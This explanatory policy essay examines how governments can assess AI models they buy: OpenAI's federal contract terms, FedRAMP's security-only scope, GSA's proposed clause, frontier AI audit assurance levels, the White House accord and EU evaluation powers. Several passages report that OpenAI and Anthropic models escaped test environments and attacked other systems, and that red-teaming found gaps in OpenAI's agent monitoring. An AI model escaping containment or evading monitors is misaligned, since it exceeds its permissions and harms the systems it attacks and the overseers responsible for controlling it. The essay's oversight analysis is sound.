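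The promise about documentation might cover more than it seems to, because the contract's definition of documentation includes what OpenAI makes public. Developers usually publish a safety report, or system card, with each major model. If a card reported that a model refused 99% of harmful requests, an agency's lawyer could argue that OpenAI had warranted that figure. OpenAI would presumably reply that the card describes past tests and is not a promise about future answers. An agency that depends on a particular result should have it written into the order.

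The liability cap also falls with the price. Suppose an agency pays $20,000 a month, and a fault in the service causes the agency to underpay thousands of pensioners. Even if the agency proved a breach of contract, it could normally recover no more than $240,000. If the price halved, the same usage would cost $10,000 a month and the cap would be $120,000. If OpenAI broke its own security commitments, the agency could also claim for indirect losses, but under the same cap. OpenAI accepts uncapped liability mainly for claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property.

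Customers also may not bypass the model's safety measures or try to discover its underlying components. An agency that wanted to try jailbreaks on its own public chatbot would therefore need OpenAI's permission, but it could attack a downloaded copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss without asking. The security addendum also requires an agency that builds its own application on OpenAI's models to screen the content for abuse, limit a chat tool to specified topics or trusted documents, and have a person review any generated code before use.

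The US government used its bargaining power to get better terms from OpenAI. The company's standard commercial terms of May 2025 let it suspend a customer for breaking its policies, require disputes to go to arbitration and make the customer cover some of OpenAI's legal costs. The government version drops the arbitration and legal-cost clauses and requires OpenAI to keep working while a dispute is resolved. A foreign ministry would have to negotiate for the same treatment. Under the government version, OpenAI may still suspend the service if the law requires it, and neither side is liable for failures caused by "governmental action". Customers would probably have no claim for damages after an order like the one that shut down two Claude models in June.

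GSA has tried to fill some of these gaps with a contract clause it proposed on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) of the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the terms. A contractor would have to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model. It would also have to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that might make the model's answers less truthful, more biased or less safe. GSA could test the model at any time without notice, and would have to disclose its test questions only if it acted on the results.

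The tests would be a real but narrow check on behaviour. They would look for untruthful answers and "ideological dogma", and the government would decide what counts as dogma. The model would also have to summarise its reasoning in a record that officials can audit, but that summary can differ from what happened inside the model. An earlier draft would also have given the government a licence for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on a vendor's policies. GSA dropped both provisions after industry objected. Comments on the new version closed on August 3. The September agreement with OpenAI incorporates GSA's AI terms, but GSA says only that these terms help safeguard government data.

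### What FedRAMP checks

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, saves agencies from each reviewing the security of the same cloud service. The vendor submits evidence about its service, and FedRAMP authorises it for data up to a certain sensitivity. An official at each agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had reached the Moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

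FedRAMP checks that outsiders can't read the data a vendor holds (confidentiality) or alter it (integrity), and that authorised users can reach it (availability). FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft policy for AI services, states that authorisation does not "certify the nature or quality of the functionality". If ChatGPT invents a court ruling for a government lawyer, all three properties may be intact, because nobody has stolen or changed any data and the service is running normally.

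OpenAI used a newer, faster FedRAMP route called 20x. Older reviews specified which protections vendors should install, while FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* has vendors measure whether their protections work. The indicators cover, for example, encrypting stored information, automating machine configuration and training developers in security. Vendors collect the evidence continuously, so they should notice when a setting drifts, which an annual inspection could miss. But FedRAMP mostly doesn't set the numbers a vendor must reach, so each agency has to judge whether the measurements are good enough.

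ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on a list of AI services that FedRAMP moved up its queue. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and separation of customers' data, and demand from at least five large agencies. None of the criteria covered how the model behaves (FedRAMP, 2025).

This narrow scope is reasonable, because security assessors are not the right people to judge whether a model gives good advice about veterans' benefits, and the answer would be different for another task. But officials may see a government approval and assume someone has checked the model's conduct.

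### How GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026, and gave federal customers access the next day. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, published in August, explains that OpenAI's existing authorisation covered the models. FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, so OpenAI could add a new model without a new certification. When the service reached the Moderate level in April, the strongest OpenAI model on it was GPT-5.5. GSA's proposed clause would have required OpenAI to give notice in early June.

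GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new family, was also one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face that summer. On July 23, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told companies with a poor approach to security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". OpenAI still kept its authorisation, and staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got the new models in late July.

These events are compatible because the attack started in OpenAI's own test systems, while the authorisation covers the service that agencies buy. OpenAI could have met every FedRAMP indicator for that service and still failed to contain a model in its laboratory. Anyone relying on the authorisation would not have learned of that failure from it.

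The US government also looked at GPT-5.6 before its public release. For weeks, only a small group of vetted partners could use the model, until the Trump administration approved a public launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). Approval for public release is weak evidence that a model suits an individual agency's work. A tax office, for example, has to run its own tests to learn how often the model misreads tax rules.

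### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the company as well as the model. Auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Because the audits would include internal systems, they would cover a test environment like the one OpenAI's models escaped from.

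The researchers define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it taken on trust from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best current practice |
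| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a look at the whole company | The company manages its main risks roughly as it claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More claims checked directly, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with less chance of a subtle error | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

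Suppose a company says that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. At the first level, an auditor might test the monitor on examples that the company supplies. At the second, the auditor would also interview engineers and read internal records to find out which agents the monitor misses. At the third, the auditor might take logs directly from the servers instead of accepting extracts. At the fourth, the auditor would have to establish that no agents were running on machines the company had not mentioned. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents when it had deep access to the monitoring system (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026).

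Most outside assessments use only public information and products. Public reports rarely describe the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether a company softened or withheld bad results. When developers grant deeper access, they usually negotiate a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Outside testing still helps, and Brundage and colleagues cite tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

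A high assurance level would not mean that a model is safe, because a perfect AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. A government needs to read the findings as well as the level, and the auditor needs standards to compare the company against. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to examine their recommendations closely. They do openly acknowledge that the two highest levels are still research goals.

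### Audits under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

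In early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set a deadline of January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for their internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set a January date for board reviews.

So the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. They might want an auditor's help writing the standards, but an auditor that helps will later be judging its own work. Even so, governments would know far more about these companies than they do now if all six auditors under the accord got the access that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AAL-2. But if the auditors mostly reviewed documents the companies had prepared, governments would learn little about how the models behave.

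### The EU's powers to evaluate models

The EU can examine a general-purpose model without the provider's consent. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider, and under Article 92 of the AI Act it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. The provider must give access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but that wording is probably broad enough to cover them.

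A provider that refuses to give the European Commission access to a general-purpose AI model can face the same fines as one that breaks the EU AI Act's other rules for these models. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. But a German ministry can't order an evaluation for its own purposes, and a model that complies with the Act may still handle questions about German pension law poorly.

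The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts such incidents outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission can examine models on the market but not some of the work done before their release, a limit much like FedRAMP's.

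### Whether confidential audits could replace open weights

In a white-box audit, the company lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity, usually under strict secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries use, such as showing certain material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a non-disclosure agreement.

In some respects, a government could learn more from an outside audit of a closed model than from open weights. The auditor could examine the training data and internal test results and interview the vendor's staff, which a ministry with only the weights cannot do. The auditor could also search for hidden behaviour with the tools researchers use on open-weight models, with help from the people who trained the model.

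A ministry relying on an outside audit would receive the auditor's opinion and, in many cases, only a summary of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A ministry with the weights can repeat a test, try one that the auditor didn't think of, or investigate a strange answer the same day. A closed vendor could offer part of this by giving government testers permanent access to a secure room where they can test the model. It would also have to let someone check that the model answering the ministry's requests is the one the auditor examined, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the audited weights and the weights on its servers.

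No audit lets a government keep a model after the vendor withdraws it, or change what the model refuses to do without the vendor's agreement. Confidential audits could therefore give a government most of the knowledge that open weights offer, and some that they don't, but none of the control. A good audit might be enough for an agency that mainly worries about bad advice or hidden faults, but even an AAL-4 audit would not help one that worries about losing access.

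### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, and under the accord AI companies hire theirs too. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one that is. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also asks who audits the AI auditors. The headline of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls this a "giant loophole" in the accord. Schellman sells AI audits, so it could benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the question is a good one.

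Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, alternative ways of paying auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US public companies.

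Governments could change how audits are paid for now because they are large customers. A purchasing agency such as GSA could add the cost of an audit to the price of a contract, choose the auditor itself and receive the full report. Vendors would probably accept these terms from a buyer with a million users. A small country would have a better chance of getting them if it bought jointly with others.

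### New versions and foreign governments

An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. They would do an extra review after a new model or a serious incident, and automated tests would run continuously.

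OpenAI's federal customers had GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July, and were offered GPT-6 Astra in September. If a new family arrives every two or three months, agencies will see about ten before the current agreement ends in December 2028. A three-month audit of one model would often be out of date by the time it was published. Findings about the company would stay relevant for longer. A government that holds the weights can keep using an old version until the auditor has tested the new one, but an agency using a closed model would need a contract clause that allows this.

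A foreign government can probably rely on a competent American audit where its interests match those of the United States, for instance on whether thieves could steal the weights or whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It has less reason to rely on an American audit of a model's political slant, or of what the vendor would do if the US government demanded a customer's data.

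A foreign government may find it hard to send its own auditor. The June export order interrupted even the UK's AI Security Institute during an evaluation. White-box access would be even easier for Washington to restrict. In past opinions, the Commerce Department exempted remote use of software from export controls only when the provider handed over no technology, and an auditor who studies a model's weights may well be receiving technology.

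Joint audits are the most promising option for close allies. British and American testers have already worked together on Kimi K3, and a similar team could examine a closed American model, with each government free to publish its own conclusions. EU members can also press the Commission to use its powers. Most other countries can do neither, so they would have to insist on buying the service only if the vendor gave access to an auditor they trust, and be willing to buy something else if it refused.
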